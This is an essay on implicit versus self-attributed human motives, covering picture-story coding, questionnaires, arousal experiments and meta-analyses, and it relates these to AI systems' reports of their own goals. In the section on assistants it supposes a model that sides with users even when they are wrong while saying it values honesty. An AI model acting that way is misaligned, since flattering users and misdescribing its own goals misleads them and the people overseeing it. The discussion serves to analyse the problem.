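# Implicit and self-attributed motives in people, and what they suggest about AI systems' reports of their goals

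## Two ways of finding out what someone wants

Psychologists who study motivation have two main ways of finding out what a person wants. They can ask, usually with a questionnaire, or they can have the person make up stories about pictures and count the themes in them. A motive that a person claims when asked is a self-attributed motive, also called an explicit motive. An implicit motive is a lasting disposition to find certain experiences rewarding, which researchers infer from indirect measures such as the stories. Since the 1950s, researchers have given both kinds of test to the same people, and the two sets of scores have hardly correlated. AI researchers now face a related problem when they ask a chatbot about its goals, because its answer may not match whatever steers its behaviour.

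In an invented example, a woman fills in a questionnaire and marks "false" beside most of the statements about hard work and high standards. She says success matters little to her, and nobody has reason to think she is lying. Then she spends half an hour writing short stories about pictures. In them, a ship's captain wants to beat his own best crossing, a boxer goes back over every punch he missed, and a laboratory worker is one experiment away from a cure. She scores low for achievement on the questionnaire and high on the stories. If both tests measure the same thing, at least one of them is wrong about her. Many motivation researchers think people have two separate sets of motives, while critics attribute much of the gap between such scores to weak tests.

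### Three motives and a questionnaire

Most of the research concerns three motives, which *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) defines by what a person enjoys. People high in the achievement motive enjoy mastering a challenging task by their own efforts. They prefer tasks that are hard but not hopeless, want feedback on how they are doing, and care little about how they compare with others. People high in the affiliation motive enjoy making, keeping and repairing warm relationships, and find separation painful. People high in the power motive enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others, which they can get from giving unasked-for advice as well as from giving orders. The name is misleading, because Schultheiss and Köllner distinguish impact from dominance. They also acknowledge that the field settled on these three motives partly by luck, and that others exist.

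Asking people about their motives is fairly simple. A standard questionnaire is the Personality Research Form, devised by the psychologist Douglas Jackson. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, gave four of its scales to 190 students at the University of Michigan. Each scale has sixteen statements, and students decide whether each one is true of them. A typical statement on the achievement scale is "I don't mind working while others are having fun", and on the affiliation scale "I go out of my way to meet people". For power, the researchers used two scales, dominance ("I feel confident when directing the activities of others") and aggression ("I often make people angry by teasing them"). A high score means the person gave many answers that fit the motive.

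The statements describe how someone behaves in general, rather than in a particular situation. A person can answer only from what they believe about themselves and are willing to report.

### The picture-story exercise

The indirect method is the picture-story exercise, in which participants write stories about pictures and answer no questions about themselves. Millisecond's *User Manual* (2023) describes the computer version that the company distributes. Participants see eight pictures in random order, each for ten seconds. The pictures show people in everyday or dramatic situations, including a ship's captain, two women in a laboratory, a couple by a river, trapeze artists and a boxer. After each picture, participants have up to five minutes to type a complete story. The whole exercise takes about 35 minutes.

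A trained coder then scores the stories using a manual. Schultheiss and colleagues used the psychologist David Winter's 1994 manual, which has six categories for power, five for achievement and four for affiliation. The coder marks each phrase that fits a category, and the number of marks for each motive is the person's raw score for it. Before scoring real data, coders practise on stories an expert has scored until they agree with the expert at least 85% of the time.

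Winter's scheme simplifies older ones. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) describes how coders used the original achievement system of 1953. They first decided whether a story mentioned competition with a standard of excellence, and looked for finer themes only if it did. These themes included an obstacle in the character's way and the character's feelings about the outcome, and each was counted at most once per story. With Winter's manual, a coder can score all three motives together, and can score speeches and diaries as well as picture stories.

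There is one more step, because people who write more have more chances to mention everything. In the Michigan sample the stories of one participant came to 942 words on average, and length correlated with the raw scores at .45 for power, .37 for achievement and .36 for affiliation. So Schultheiss and colleagues used regression. They fitted a line that predicts the motive score from length, and kept only the difference between the actual and the predicted score. In symbols, with *L* for length,

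corrected score = raw score − (a + b × *L*),

which they then rescaled so that the average person has 0 and a typical deviation from the average is 1.

In the published figures, the mean achievement score was 5.56, and the fitted line rises by about 0.4 points for every extra hundred words. Suppose two people both score 9. One wrote about 1,200 words, so the line predicts 6.6 for her, and her rescaled score is 0.9 above average. The other wrote about 680 words, so the line predicts 4.5 for him, and his rescaled score is 1.7 above average. His is higher because he used the same number of achievement phrases in a little over half as many words.

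### How coders know what to count

Motivation researchers use arousal studies to decide which themes in a story count as signs of a motive. They stir up the motive in some people, leave others alone, have everyone write stories, and see which themes are more frequent in the first group's stories. This is their basis for counting a phrase like "she wanted to find a better way" as a sign of achievement motivation. Without such a test, a coding manual could simply be a list of its writer's hunches, because a clever reader can find almost anything in a story.

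The approach started with hunger, which is an easy need to arouse. In the 1940s the psychologists David McClelland and John Atkinson had people write stories after sixteen hours without food. These stories dealt with getting food and going without it, unlike those of people who had just eaten breakfast. McClelland and his colleagues later did the same for achievement, as Schultheiss and Köllner recount. Some participants met with success, failure or both before they wrote, and others wrote under neutral conditions. For power, Winter compared stories by people who had heard charismatic speeches with stories by people who had heard travel reports. For intimacy, which is closely related to affiliation, Dan McAdams compared stories students wrote at a party or at their initiation into a fraternity or sorority with stories students wrote in a classroom. In every case the researchers looked for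 themes that coders could recognise reliably and that separated the two groups, and put those themes in the manuals.

This gives the measure a causal basis. Schultheiss and Köllner rely on an account of validity by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it change the test score. A correlation alone does not establish that. If people with high achievement scores also do well in business, verbal skill might explain both. But if experimenters arouse the motive and the theme count goes up, they have some direct evidence that the motive drives the count.

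An arousal experiment gives stronger evidence when only the motive changes. McAdams's comparison of a party with a classroom is weaker because the two differ in many ways besides warmth. Schultheiss and Pang note that researchers built some coding systems by comparing existing groups who were supposed to differ in a motive, without manipulating anything. Still, an arousal test can cast doubt on a coding system. Decades after Heckhausen published his 1963 system for scoring hope of success and fear of failure, Hofer and colleagues put it through such a test and could not confirm it.

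The experiments show that a temporary state changes what people write. A researcher who gives the exercise to people in a neutral room and reads a high score as a lasting disposition is assuming that some people are often in something like the aroused state, or enter it more easily than others. That assumption is reasonable, but the arousal studies do not prove it, and the dispute about the test's reliability is partly about how stable the scores are over time.

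### A story, scored

Here is a three-sentence story that someone might write about the two women in the laboratory:

> Ruth, who runs the laboratory, has spent the winter looking for a better way to keep the cells alive. Her friend Dana stays on after work, and they laugh together over cold coffee. When the last dish turns cloudy, Ruth is angry with herself for the mistake.

A coder using Winter's manual would probably mark it like this. The last column shows the statement on the same theme from a questionnaire that Schultheiss and colleagues wrote to match Winter's categories.

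| Phrase in the story | Winter's category | Matching questionnaire statement |
|---|---|---|
| "looking for a better way" | Achievement: words that mark a performance as good or better | "I would give my best on the task at hand." |
| "sit laughing over cold coffee" | Affiliation: friendly shared activities | "I would share friendly activities with the other person(s)." |
| "angry with herself for the slip" | Achievement: failure, doing badly | "I would be dissatisfied if I did not do well on the task." |

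The raw score is two for achievement, one for affiliation and none for power. "Runs the laboratory" does not score for power because Winter's categories do not include holding a formal position. The story would have scored for power if Ruth had bullied Dana into staying late or tried to impress her.

The two right-hand columns cover the same themes, but the people producing the data do different things. The writer of the story says that Ruth minds about the slip and makes no claim about herself. Someone who fills in the questionnaire sees the same picture, imagines being one of the people in it, and answers true or false to fourteen statements about what they would think, feel or try to do. With eight pictures, that makes 112 answers. Schultheiss and colleagues matched the pictures and themes because ordinary questionnaires and picture stories differ in so many ways that a low correlation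 between them might mean very little. Even with this matching, most of the questionnaire's correlations with the story scores were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Programs that code people's stories

Coding is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. The early programs looked for marker words, but they never replaced human coders, because a single word seldom shows whether a motive theme is present. For example, "better" counts in "a better way" but presumably not in "her cold was better". Language models, which learn the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text, handle such differences in context much more easily. Researchers now take an existing model and train it further (fine-tune it) on sentences that experts have already coded.

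Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, worked with 85,028 such sentences. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For people whose stories were not used in training, their fine-tuned program agreed with the expert scores at .88 for achievement, .90 for power and .92 for affiliation, according to their supplement. (The abstract's figures, .85, .87 and .89, match a version without fine-tuning.) The figures they give for human coders, .81, .75 and .82, are averages from earlier studies. The title's claim therefore compares agreement on one set of stories with agreement on several others, and the program had the advantage of learning from the same pool of coded data that supplied most of its test. On two smaller outside datasets,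 its agreement was still between .84 and .94.

The match is looser for individual sentences, from .65 for power to .74 for affiliation, probably because some mistakes cancel out when the program adds up all of one person's sentences. Nilsson and colleagues also had three new coders look at sentences on which the program and the original experts strongly disagreed, and the new coders sided with the program in 85% of them. The program's codes also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments, which is probably the most relevant check because the categories came from experiments of that kind.

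A second group, Pang, Ring and Huang (2026), reports that their program's scores correlate near or above .85 with expert scores on the practice sentences from Winter's manual. Ring (2026) adds in *Motivational Computing* that they trained it on more than 350,000 coded sentences. He says it does badly on idiom, metaphor and anything left implicit, and he advises researchers to keep checking its codes by hand.

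The programs do not agree very closely with each other. In *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, Ring (2026) ran three of them on the 1,358 sentences from Winter's manual. Coding each motive separately gives 4,074 yes-or-no decisions, of which human coders marked 473 as yes. His own group's program caught 373 of these with 64 false alarms, while Nilsson's caught 358 with 187 false alarms. Correlations with the human codes ran from .77 to .86 for his program and from .60 to .71 for Nilsson's. Ring was evaluating his own group's program, and his test put Nilsson's at a disadvantage because he rounded every sentence to yes or no, whereas Nilsson and colleagues designed theirs to add up probabilities over everything a person wrote. Still, some people's scores will probably change if a researcher switches programs.

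In all of this work, the language model replaces the human coder, and the scores describe the person who wrote the stories. High agreement shows that a program can apply Winter's categories, but it is no evidence about whether the program has motives. Some researchers have also had language models write the stories, which is a different experiment with its own problems.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

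Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text in a suitable style, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. It may respond to a question by answering it or by writing four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

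Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with example conversations that contain the kind of replies they want, and train the model to produce similar ones. The model then generates answers to requests, and these get scores from people who compare them, from a second model trained to predict such comparisons, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of computer code runs correctly. Further training uses the scores as rewards, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The result is a fairly steady character, or persona, that answers politely, declines some requests and refers to itself as "I".

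Someone can ask an AI system's persona what it wants. A goal report is anything the system says about its own goals, values or likely conduct, typically something like "I try to be helpful and honest." Such a report could come from the text the model learned to predict, since people and fictional robots describe their aims throughout it. Developers may also have included sample answers about the assistant's values in the example conversations used for training. The report may still be accurate, but its fluency is not evidence either way.

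An operative goal is whatever consistently steers a system's choices, whether or not the system states it. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to rate answers slightly higher when the answers agreed with them. Post-training could then produce an assistant that sides with its users even when they are wrong, but still says, when asked, that it values honesty above all. Agreement would be one of its operative goals, even though the goal it reports is honesty. To establish this, a researcher would have to find the same tendency across many topics and wordings, preferably in cases where agreeing made the answer worse by some other standard that the training also rewarded.

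An implicit motive is a disposition to enjoy something, and Schultheiss and Köllner tie it to feeling and to the body. Saying that an AI system has an operative goal only describes a pattern in what it does, and that pattern may turn out to be narrow or vanish when the persona changes. The word "reward" also has different meanings in the two cases: for the woman with her stories it means something she enjoys, while in post-training it means a number used to adjust the model's parameters.

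## The case that people have two separate sets of motives

A woman who marks "false" beside most questionnaire statements about hard work, but writes stories full of striving, may have two accurate scores. David McClelland, who helped devise the picture-story method, came to believe that the questionnaire measures what she values and the stories reflect what she enjoys, which can differ.

McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger give the fullest statement of this view in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989). They argue that the same person has two kinds of motive, which are acquired differently, are aroused by different things, and lead to different behaviour.

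### Needs and values

The idea that people have two separate sets of motives goes back to the early 1950s, when McClelland and his colleagues tried to show that the achievement motive works like hunger. A hungry rat is more active than a fed one, heads for places where it has found food, and learns a maze faster. People whose stories scored high for achievement behaved somewhat like this, solving more anagrams and getting through more arithmetic. A self-reported desire for achievement did not help learning in the same way, and the group concluded that such desires do not function as motives.

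In 1955 Richard deCharms, working with McClelland and two others, found that people's story scores and questionnaire scores were uncorrelated. The story score predicted how well people did on anagrams, while the questionnaire score predicted how much they agreed with an expert's judgments about works of art. DeCharms and his colleagues therefore proposed separate names, *n Achievement* (for need) for what the stories measure and *v Achievement* (for value) for what people claim.

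This result is hard to dismiss by calling the questionnaire a bad test, because the questionnaire did predict agreement with an expert. A critic could say that it predicted the wrong thing, since agreeing with an expert is closer to deference than to achievement. McClelland and his supporters can accept much of this criticism, because they think people take their self-attributed motives largely from other people's standards. Someone who claims to value excellence might well look to an authority to find out what is excellent.

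Few researchers adopted the two names. In *An implicit motive perspective on competence*, Schultheiss and Brunstein (2005) describe how both camps glossed over the low correlation between the two measures, ignored the other side's measure, or questioned its reliability. They agree with McClelland and Koestner that the shared label caused some of the confusion, because people expected two scores called "the achievement motive" to measure the same thing.

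### Where each kind of motive comes from

On this theory an implicit motive starts with pleasure. A child struggles with a puzzle, solves it and enjoys the success. After enough episodes like this, the sight of a hard puzzle makes the child expect the pleasure, much as a dog learns to expect food when it hears a bell. The expectation can then spread to other kinds of task. Schultheiss and Brunstein suggest that it spreads outwards from where it began, so a child who first felt this pleasure at the piano will look for it in other piano pieces.

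Parents can strengthen the link. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, adults with a strong achievement motive tend to have had parents who set them challenges suited to their age, showed affection when they managed alone, and punished failure. The child needs very little language to learn from this.

Self-attributed motives depend on language. Family, friends and teachers tell children what is worth wanting, and children come to describe themselves in those terms. People also infer their motives from their own conduct. A student with excellent marks may decide that she is ambitious, even if she only wanted to please her father. McClelland and his colleagues also assigned the two kinds of motive to different parts of the brain. *Implicit and Self-Attributed Achievement Motives* (Thrash and Elliot, 2002) summarises their theory as holding that implicit motives are emotional associations rooted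 in the midbrain, while self-attributed motives are ideas about oneself that depend on the cortex.

A drug study offers some evidence for the emotional half of this. In 1975 Bäumler gave one group of people a drug that increases the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in seeking rewards, a second group a drug that reduces it, and a third a placebo. People on the dopamine-increasing drug wrote the most about hoping for success, and people on the dopamine-reducing drug wrote the least. Schultheiss and Brunstein mention no matching test of questionnaire answers. If those answers had stayed the same under both drugs, the result would be much stronger evidence for two systems.

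The main evidence for the claim about childhood is a follow-up study that McClelland and David Pilon published in 1983. Researchers had interviewed mothers about child-rearing when the children were five, and McClelland and Pilon tested the children as adults. Adults with high achievement scores tended to have been fed on strict schedules and toilet trained strictly. Those with high power scores tended to have parents who had tolerated sexual and aggressive behaviour. Those with high affiliation scores tended to have parents who had praised them a lot and mothers who had responded less to their crying.

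This supports an early origin better than an origin before language. Feeding and toilet training mostly come before fluent speech, but praise consists largely of words, and a five-year-old understands a rule against hitting. The mothers were also describing infancy from memory. Schultheiss and Köllner add that motives may keep developing in adolescence and adulthood. They also report that power scores correlate with a ratio of finger lengths that reflects hormone levels in the womb, so some of the difference between people may arise before any learning.

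Thrash and Elliot point out that McClelland and his colleagues never defined implicit motives as strictly inaccessible, and thought that people could discover them through rigorous self-examination. Implicit motives are hard to put into words because people did not acquire them in words. Later writers, including Schultheiss and Köllner, define them as operating outside awareness. In *An information processing account of implicit motive arousal*, Schultheiss (2001) takes a position in between, that a person may be aware of an impulse or a feeling but not of what set it off. The woman in the example could know that she was pleased to beat last month's result but never have counted such moments as evidence about what kind of person she is.

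### What arouses them, and what people then do

McClelland and his colleagues thought that implicit motives respond to task incentives, which are rewards in the activity itself. For the achievement motive, this is the pleasure of getting better at something hard. They thought self-attributed motives respond to social incentives, such as an instruction to do well or news that others have done better. So someone with a high questionnaire score should try to excel when an experimenter stresses that it is important, and someone with a high story score should care more about whether the task is interesting.

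McClelland described the difference in behaviour with two terms from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *Operant* behaviour is what people do without any identifiable prompt, such as how they spend a free evening or the kind of work they drift towards over twenty years. *Respondent* behaviour answers a definite prompt, such as being asked to choose between two tasks. McClelland expected implicit motives to show up in operant behaviour, especially when researchers add it up over a long time, and self-attributed motives in respondent behaviour. He also classified picture-story tests as operant, because an ambiguous picture leaves the storyteller a lot of freedom, and true-or-false questionnaires as respondent, because they leave almost none.

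Schultheiss and Brunstein describe a division of labour in which implicit motives supply energy and self-attributed motives channel it, for example by settling which part of life a person tries to excel in. A self-attributed motive can also override an impulse, as when people go to the dentist despite expecting discomfort.

On this account, the invented woman should become absorbed in any difficult activity that lets her see her own progress, perhaps gardening or learning a new language. But she may turn down a promotion her manager offers, because she does not think of herself as ambitious. Someone who saw only the refusal would conclude that she is not ambitious, as her questionnaire answers suggest.

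### What results the theory needs

Two scores that hardly correlate are weak evidence for two motives, because one of the measures may be faulty. For the theory to be right, each score has to predict something that the other does not.

A little algebra makes this more exact. Suppose there is only one achievement motive, and the story test and the questionnaire both measure it with some error. Let *s* be the correlation between the story score and the motive, and *q* the correlation between the questionnaire score and the motive. Let *e* be the correlation between the motive and how hard people work, and *c* the correlation between the motive and what they choose. If the motive is the only thing that connects the tests with the outcomes, then:

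- story score and effort correlate at *s* × *e*
- questionnaire score and choice correlate at *q* × *c*
- story score and choice correlate at *s* × *c*
- questionnaire score and effort correlate at *q* × *e*

The top two and the bottom two both multiply to *s* × *q* × *e* × *c*, so with one motive the two products must be equal. A bad test makes *s* or *q* small, which shrinks both products by the same factor.

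If people have two motives of the kind McClelland describes, the product of the two highest correlations should be clearly larger than the product of the other two. In an invented example, the story score correlates .30 with effort and .05 with choice, and the questionnaire score correlates .05 with effort and .40 with choice. The products are .12 and .0025, and a single motive could produce that difference only by chance, however poor the tests were.

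This reasoning assumes that a motive is the only link between each measure and the behavior it predicts, but there may be others. Someone who has just marked "I enjoy difficult work" as true may carry on with a difficult task to be consistent. One motive plus a wish for consistency could then produce the same pattern as two motives. McClelland's side can reasonably reply that living up to one's self-description is most of what they mean by a self-attributed motive. The disagreement is then partly about whether a self-image counts as a motive. Intelligence is a harder alternative for them to answer, because it could affect both the stories and the performance.

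The theory also makes a claim about incentives, so an experiment has to vary them. According to Schultheiss and Brunstein, researchers running a straightforward test must give both measures to the same people, vary the incentives for each motive independently, and record effort separately from decisions.

### Effort and choice

Joachim Brunstein and Sven Hoyer ran an experiment of this kind in 2002, which Schultheiss and Brunstein describe in detail. Their 88 students wrote stories about pictures and filled in an achievement questionnaire, and the two scores correlated at only .08. The students then did a concentration task that required them to respond as fast as possible to things that appeared on a screen.

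After each block of the task, every student saw two graphs. One compared their performance with their own earlier performance, and the other compared it with that of "previous participants". The experimenters chose independently whether each graph went up or down, so a student might see that she was getting worse compared with her earlier performance but moving ahead of previous participants. After the sixth block, the students could continue with the task or switch to one unrelated to achievement.

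| | Response speed (effort) | Decision to continue (choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Story score | Higher scorers were faster when their own performance seemed to be falling (−.33 with response time) and slower when it seemed to be rising (.27) | No reliable relation |
| Questionnaire score | No reliable relation | Higher scorers continued more often when they seemed to be falling behind others (.46), but not when they seemed to be pulling ahead (−.05) |

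The negative correlation in the top row means shorter response times. Students with a strong implicit motive worked harder after bad news about their own progress and eased off after good news. This makes sense if they enjoy a challenge, because a falling graph is a sign that the task is still hard. Comparison with others made no difference to their effort. For students who described themselves as achievers, comparison with others affected whether they decided to carry on, but not their speed.

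The theory requires this crossed pattern. The pattern also suggests that the empty cells in the table are not simply the result of noisy measures. A single yes-or-no decision is a crude measure, but the questionnaire predicted it, so it was not just noise. The speed measure was not just noise either, since the story score predicted it.

The sample is small, though. If the students were split evenly, about 44 saw each version of a graph. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could then be anywhere from about .03 to .57 where the study found .33, and from about .2 to .7 where it found .46. The empty cells are even less certain, because a study of 88 people misses a true correlation of .2 about half the time. The experiment is good evidence that the two scores behave differently, but much weaker evidence that the story score has no bearing on choice.

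Brunstein and Maier (2005), in *Implicit and self-attributed motives to achieve*, tested the same division with the same two kinds of feedback. The implicit motive predicted effort, again measured by performance on the task, when people could follow their own progress. The self-attributed motive predicted choice, measured by whether people continued with the task, when they could compare themselves with others. The article's subtitle calls the motives "two separate but interacting needs", which fits the idea that one supplies energy and the other directs it. Schultheiss and Köllner also conclude from this work that people with a strong implicit achievement motive increase their effort only if the feedback suggests that the task is challenging.

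These results could depend on some peculiarity of writing stories, so it helps that Brunstein also used a different indirect measure. In *Assessing individual differences in achievement motivation with the Implicit Association Test*, Brunstein and Schmitt (2004) had 88 students sort words at speed. In this type of test, researchers compare how fast people sort when words about themselves share a response key with, say, achievement words, and when the pairing is reversed. The students' scores were uncorrelated with their self-ratings. When the students got feedback on a concentration test, the sorting scores predicted how well they did but not how much they reported enjoying it. Their self-ratings predicted reported enjoyment but were unrelated to performance.

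The result for enjoyment is odd, because an implicit motive is supposed to be a disposition to enjoy something, so an indirect measure of it ought to predict enjoyment. The usual defence is that a report of enjoyment is a statement about oneself and so belongs to the self-attributed side. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier study by Brunstein, Schultheiss and Ruth Grässmann, which Schultheiss cites, in which people high in an implicit motive did report more satisfaction when they got what the motive aims at. If reports of pleasure count as evidence in one study and only as self-description in another, the theory needs a way to determine in advance which they will be.

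### Across many studies

Single experiments on motives have had mixed results. Schultheiss describes a 1966 review in which Eric Klinger found that only about half of the published studies linked story scores for achievement to performance. Klinger wondered whether the stories measured motivation at all. Under the 1989 theory, the studies that found no link may have used the wrong incentives or measured an outcome that implicit motives do not affect.

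William Spangler tested this in 1992 with two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 105 articles on achievement. Both the story measure and questionnaires predicted behaviour on average, and the story measure did somewhat better. Its correlations were especially large for outcomes such as career success when the activity itself offered the incentive. Questionnaires did best when there were social incentives. McClelland and his colleagues would have expected all of these results.

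Spangler also unexpectedly found that when social incentives were present, people with high story scores did worse than people with low ones. The theory implies that social incentives should affect only self-attributed motives, so Schultheiss treats this result as a serious problem for it. Schultheiss and Köllner suggest a possible explanation, which is that people high in the achievement motive want to solve a task in their own way, and lose interest and stop trying when somebody gives them explicit directions. This is plausible, but it means that social pressure does affect the implicit motive, by spoiling the activity.

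The studies in a meta-analysis of this kind also differ in many ways besides the incentive. A study with strong social incentives is likely to be a short laboratory task with students, while a study of careers covers years of real work. The pattern Spangler found supports the experiments, but the experiments are stronger evidence about cause.

### Careers

Careers offer one way to test whether implicit motives show up in what people do over the long run. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis studied managers at the American telephone company AT&T who had written picture stories when they joined, and looked at how far they had risen eight and sixteen years later. Managers in non-technical jobs were more likely to have been promoted if they had a fairly strong power motive, a weak affiliation motive and a strong tendency towards restraint, which researchers measure by counting negations such as "not"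 in the stories. The achievement motive was linked to promotion only at the lower levels, where promotion depends more on a manager's own work. None of the scores predicted promotion for technical managers.

Remarkably, a few short stories about pictures can help predict someone's rank sixteen years later. The results also point in a sensible direction. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, people with a strong achievement motive often do well running their own business, where they control everything and can check the cash flow every day. They do less well in jobs that consist of delegating, finding compromises and making decisions about staff, because that work offers them little of what they enjoy.

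Findings about careers are less clear evidence for two systems. To show a separation, a study would need questionnaire scores from the same managers, and those scores would have to predict a different set of outcomes. Schultheiss and Köllner also report that a strong affiliation motive helps managers in recent studies but got in the way in older ones, and they attribute the change to workplaces that now demand more attention to people. They may be right, but if the same motive can help or harm depending on the job, and its effect also depends on how often someone writes "not", almost any result is easy to explain after the fact.

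The same caution applies to the best-known political findings. David Winter has scored the speeches of American presidents, and Schultheiss and Köllner report from his work that presidents with high power scores were more likely to start armed conflicts and to be assassinated, and that historians rate them more highly. There have been few presidents, and modern presidents' speeches are partly the work of speechwriters.

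### From tasks and people to experiences and words

Schultheiss accepts that there are two systems, but he thinks McClelland was wrong about what separates them. The claim that implicit motives produce behaviour without identifiable prompts contradicts the way researchers have always worked. They chose pictures of people at machines or over open books because such pictures bring out achievement themes, and they deliberately aroused the motives in their experiments. They also could not have written the coding manuals without being able to identify what arouses an implicit motive.

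He finds the distinction between task and social incentives nearly as troublesome, and compares two experiments to show why. In one, Richard Koestner and colleagues told participants that people remember words related to their own personality best, and that people interested in achievement are better at remembering how hard others work. This counted as a social incentive, and the questionnaire score predicted what participants remembered. In the other, McClelland gave people arithmetic problems and told them to do their very best, adding, "I want to see who can do the most problems in five minutes." That sounds at least as social, yet the story score predicted what people remembered and the questionnaire score did not.

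Schultheiss proposes that the two kinds of motive respond to incentives in different forms. In his account, implicit motives belong to an *experiential system*, which deals with what people see, hear and feel directly, such as a smile, an angry voice or the sensation of getting faster at something. Self-attributed motives belong to a *verbal-symbolic system*, which deals with language. This may explain why the two experiments clash, although this is an inference from his account. Koestner's participants received a purely verbal statement about what kind of person remembers what. McClelland's participants presumably went on to do the arithmetic against the clock, and so experienced the challenge directly.

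He and Brunstein changed the claim about behaviour to match. Instead of operant and respondent behaviour, they distinguish *procedural* measures, which capture how a person does something, from *declarative* ones, which capture judgments, attitudes and decisions. Response speed in the concentration task is procedural, and the decision to continue the task is declarative. This revision gives researchers something they can vary and measure, whereas it is hard to add "the pleasure in the activity itself" to one group's task and leave it out of another's.

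*Implicit motives: Current topics and future directions* (Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues, 2010) collects the evidence for the revised theory. In 1967 Klinger had experimenters behave in either a friendly or an achievement-oriented way, and participants then wrote more about affiliation or achievement, respectively. This happened even when participants saw the experimenter only on a video screen, without sound. In two later studies, people with strong power or affiliation motives paid more attention to emotional faces than people with weak motives did.

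Other experiments tested learning that people do not notice. Pairs of participants competed on a task with a hidden sequence of movements, and the researchers arranged the feedback so that one person in each pair clearly won. Among people with a strong power motive, winners learned the sequence better and losers learned it worse. People with a weak power motive showed neither effect. In men, testosterone also rose in power-motivated winners and fell in power-motivated losers, and this change accounted statistically for the effect on learning. These results are hard to explain as people acting out a self-image, because people cannot easily adjust their testosterone to match one.

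Still, these findings mostly show that story scores predict responses people do not deliberately choose, which is only half of the theory. The case also requires that questionnaire scores fail to predict the same responses, and the review does not report that comparison for the experiments on faces and contests. It also lists open questions central to the theory, including whether implicit motives affect only automatic attention or deliberate attention as well.

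The distinction between experience and words is also less clear in practice than in theory. People respond to the pictures in writing, and the charismatic speeches that Winter used to arouse the power motive consist of words, although listeners also take in the speaker's voice and manner. Klinger's silent video shows that manner can be enough to arouse an implicit motive. It does not show that words have no effect, and the results of the arousal studies would be puzzling if they had none.

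Schultheiss's version does explain how the two systems might come together. People can translate between them by putting a feeling into words, or by turning a verbal goal into a vivid image of pursuing it. He calls this *referential processing*, and expects the two sets of motives to drift apart in people who do little of it. This is a useful addition to the 1989 theory, which mainly explains why the scores should differ and offers less explanation of why they differ more in some people than in others. If he is right, people who habitually put their feelings into words should show similar motives on a questionnaire and in their stories.

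## The case that the separation is overstated

Across many studies, people's scores on the stories and the questionnaire are weakly related, and some researchers think better tests would show a stronger connection. If the two measures reflected separate systems, the scores should be almost unrelated. Todd Thrash and Andrew Elliot, who have done much of the work on this side, accept that there are two kinds of motive, but they think McClelland's followers have mistaken a weak connection for no connection, partly because the usual studies make it look weaker than it is.

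### How large the overlap is

Spangler's 1992 review also gave the first pooled estimate of the overlap, an average of .088 across 36 correlations between story scores and self-reports of achievement. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled the correlations for all three motives. They searched for studies from 1953 to April 2009 and found 56 separate samples with 6,151 people, mostly students. They gave larger samples more weight, then raised the correlations to correct for measurement error.

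| Motive | Average correlation | After correction for measurement error | 95% confidence interval of the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | .095 | .130 | .077 to .183 |
| Achievement | .110 | .139 | .080 to .198 |
| Affiliation | .092 | .116 | .050 to .182 |
| Power | .026 | .038 | −.055 to .131 |

The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For every motive except power, the whole range lies above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overlap.

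The overlap is still very small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, and .130 squared is 1.7%. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .130 puts about 54% of people on the same side of the average on both tests, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

Köllner and Schultheiss call this independence. They argue that two measures of people will hardly ever correlate at exactly zero over many studies, so researchers need a standard for "small enough". They take theirs from research on impulsivity, where Cyders and Coskunpinar found an average correlation of .097 between questionnaires and laboratory tasks and concluded that the two should not share a name. Questionnaires about attitudes correlate at .24 with speeded sorting tests of the kind Brunstein and Schmitt used, which Köllner and Schultheiss think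 would perhaps be too high for independence. They add that something unrelated to motives, such as time of day or a person's general emotional tone, could affect both scores and produce a small correlation.

Thrash, Maruskin and Martin (2012), in *Implicit–Explicit Motive Congruence*, conclude from their own review that, contrary to the prevailing view, implicit and self-attributed motives are positively correlated once researchers overcome faults such as unreliable measurement. They also call the relation weak enough that we can learn something important about a person from a gap between their two scores. The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests. They disagree about whether the true correlation is roughly .1 or much larger but hidden by poor methods.

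The correlations vary a lot between studies, from −.21 to .61, and chance differences between samples account for only about 39% of that variation. A few studies strongly affect the average. The highest correlation comes from Sinha and Prasad's sample of 260 students. Without it, the average falls from .095 to about .07, by a rough calculation from the published table. Köllner and Schultheiss reached the same conclusions with and without such outliers.

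Unexpectedly, the strongest pattern Köllner and Schultheiss found was that older studies report larger correlations. From about 2000, the trend line is indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that early researchers wanted a quick questionnaire to replace the laborious stories, and published the studies in which the two agreed. Once McClelland's theory became popular, they suggest, studies in which the two disagreed were easier to publish. If they are right, even a correlation of .130 is too high.

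A doubter can answer that the bias may since have reversed. Köllner and Schultheiss themselves point out that a correlation near zero has confirmed the general theory since the 1980s, so researchers who find one have little reason to ask whether their questionnaire was any good. The trend over time fits either account. The largest samples are better evidence, because chance affects them less and researchers are less likely to leave them unpublished. The three samples with more than 300 people had correlations of .000, .025 and .043.

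### Questions that do not match the stories

A low correlation between two tests is hard to interpret when they cover different things. Schultheiss and colleagues found that only five of the sixteen statements on the dominance scale of the Personality Research Form fit Winter's category for controlling others. None fit his categories for giving unasked-for advice or stirring strong emotions in others, and four are about positions of authority, such as being a judge, which do not count under his manual. Someone who loves giving advice but has no wish to be a judge could have a single power motive and still score high on the stories and low on the questionnaire.

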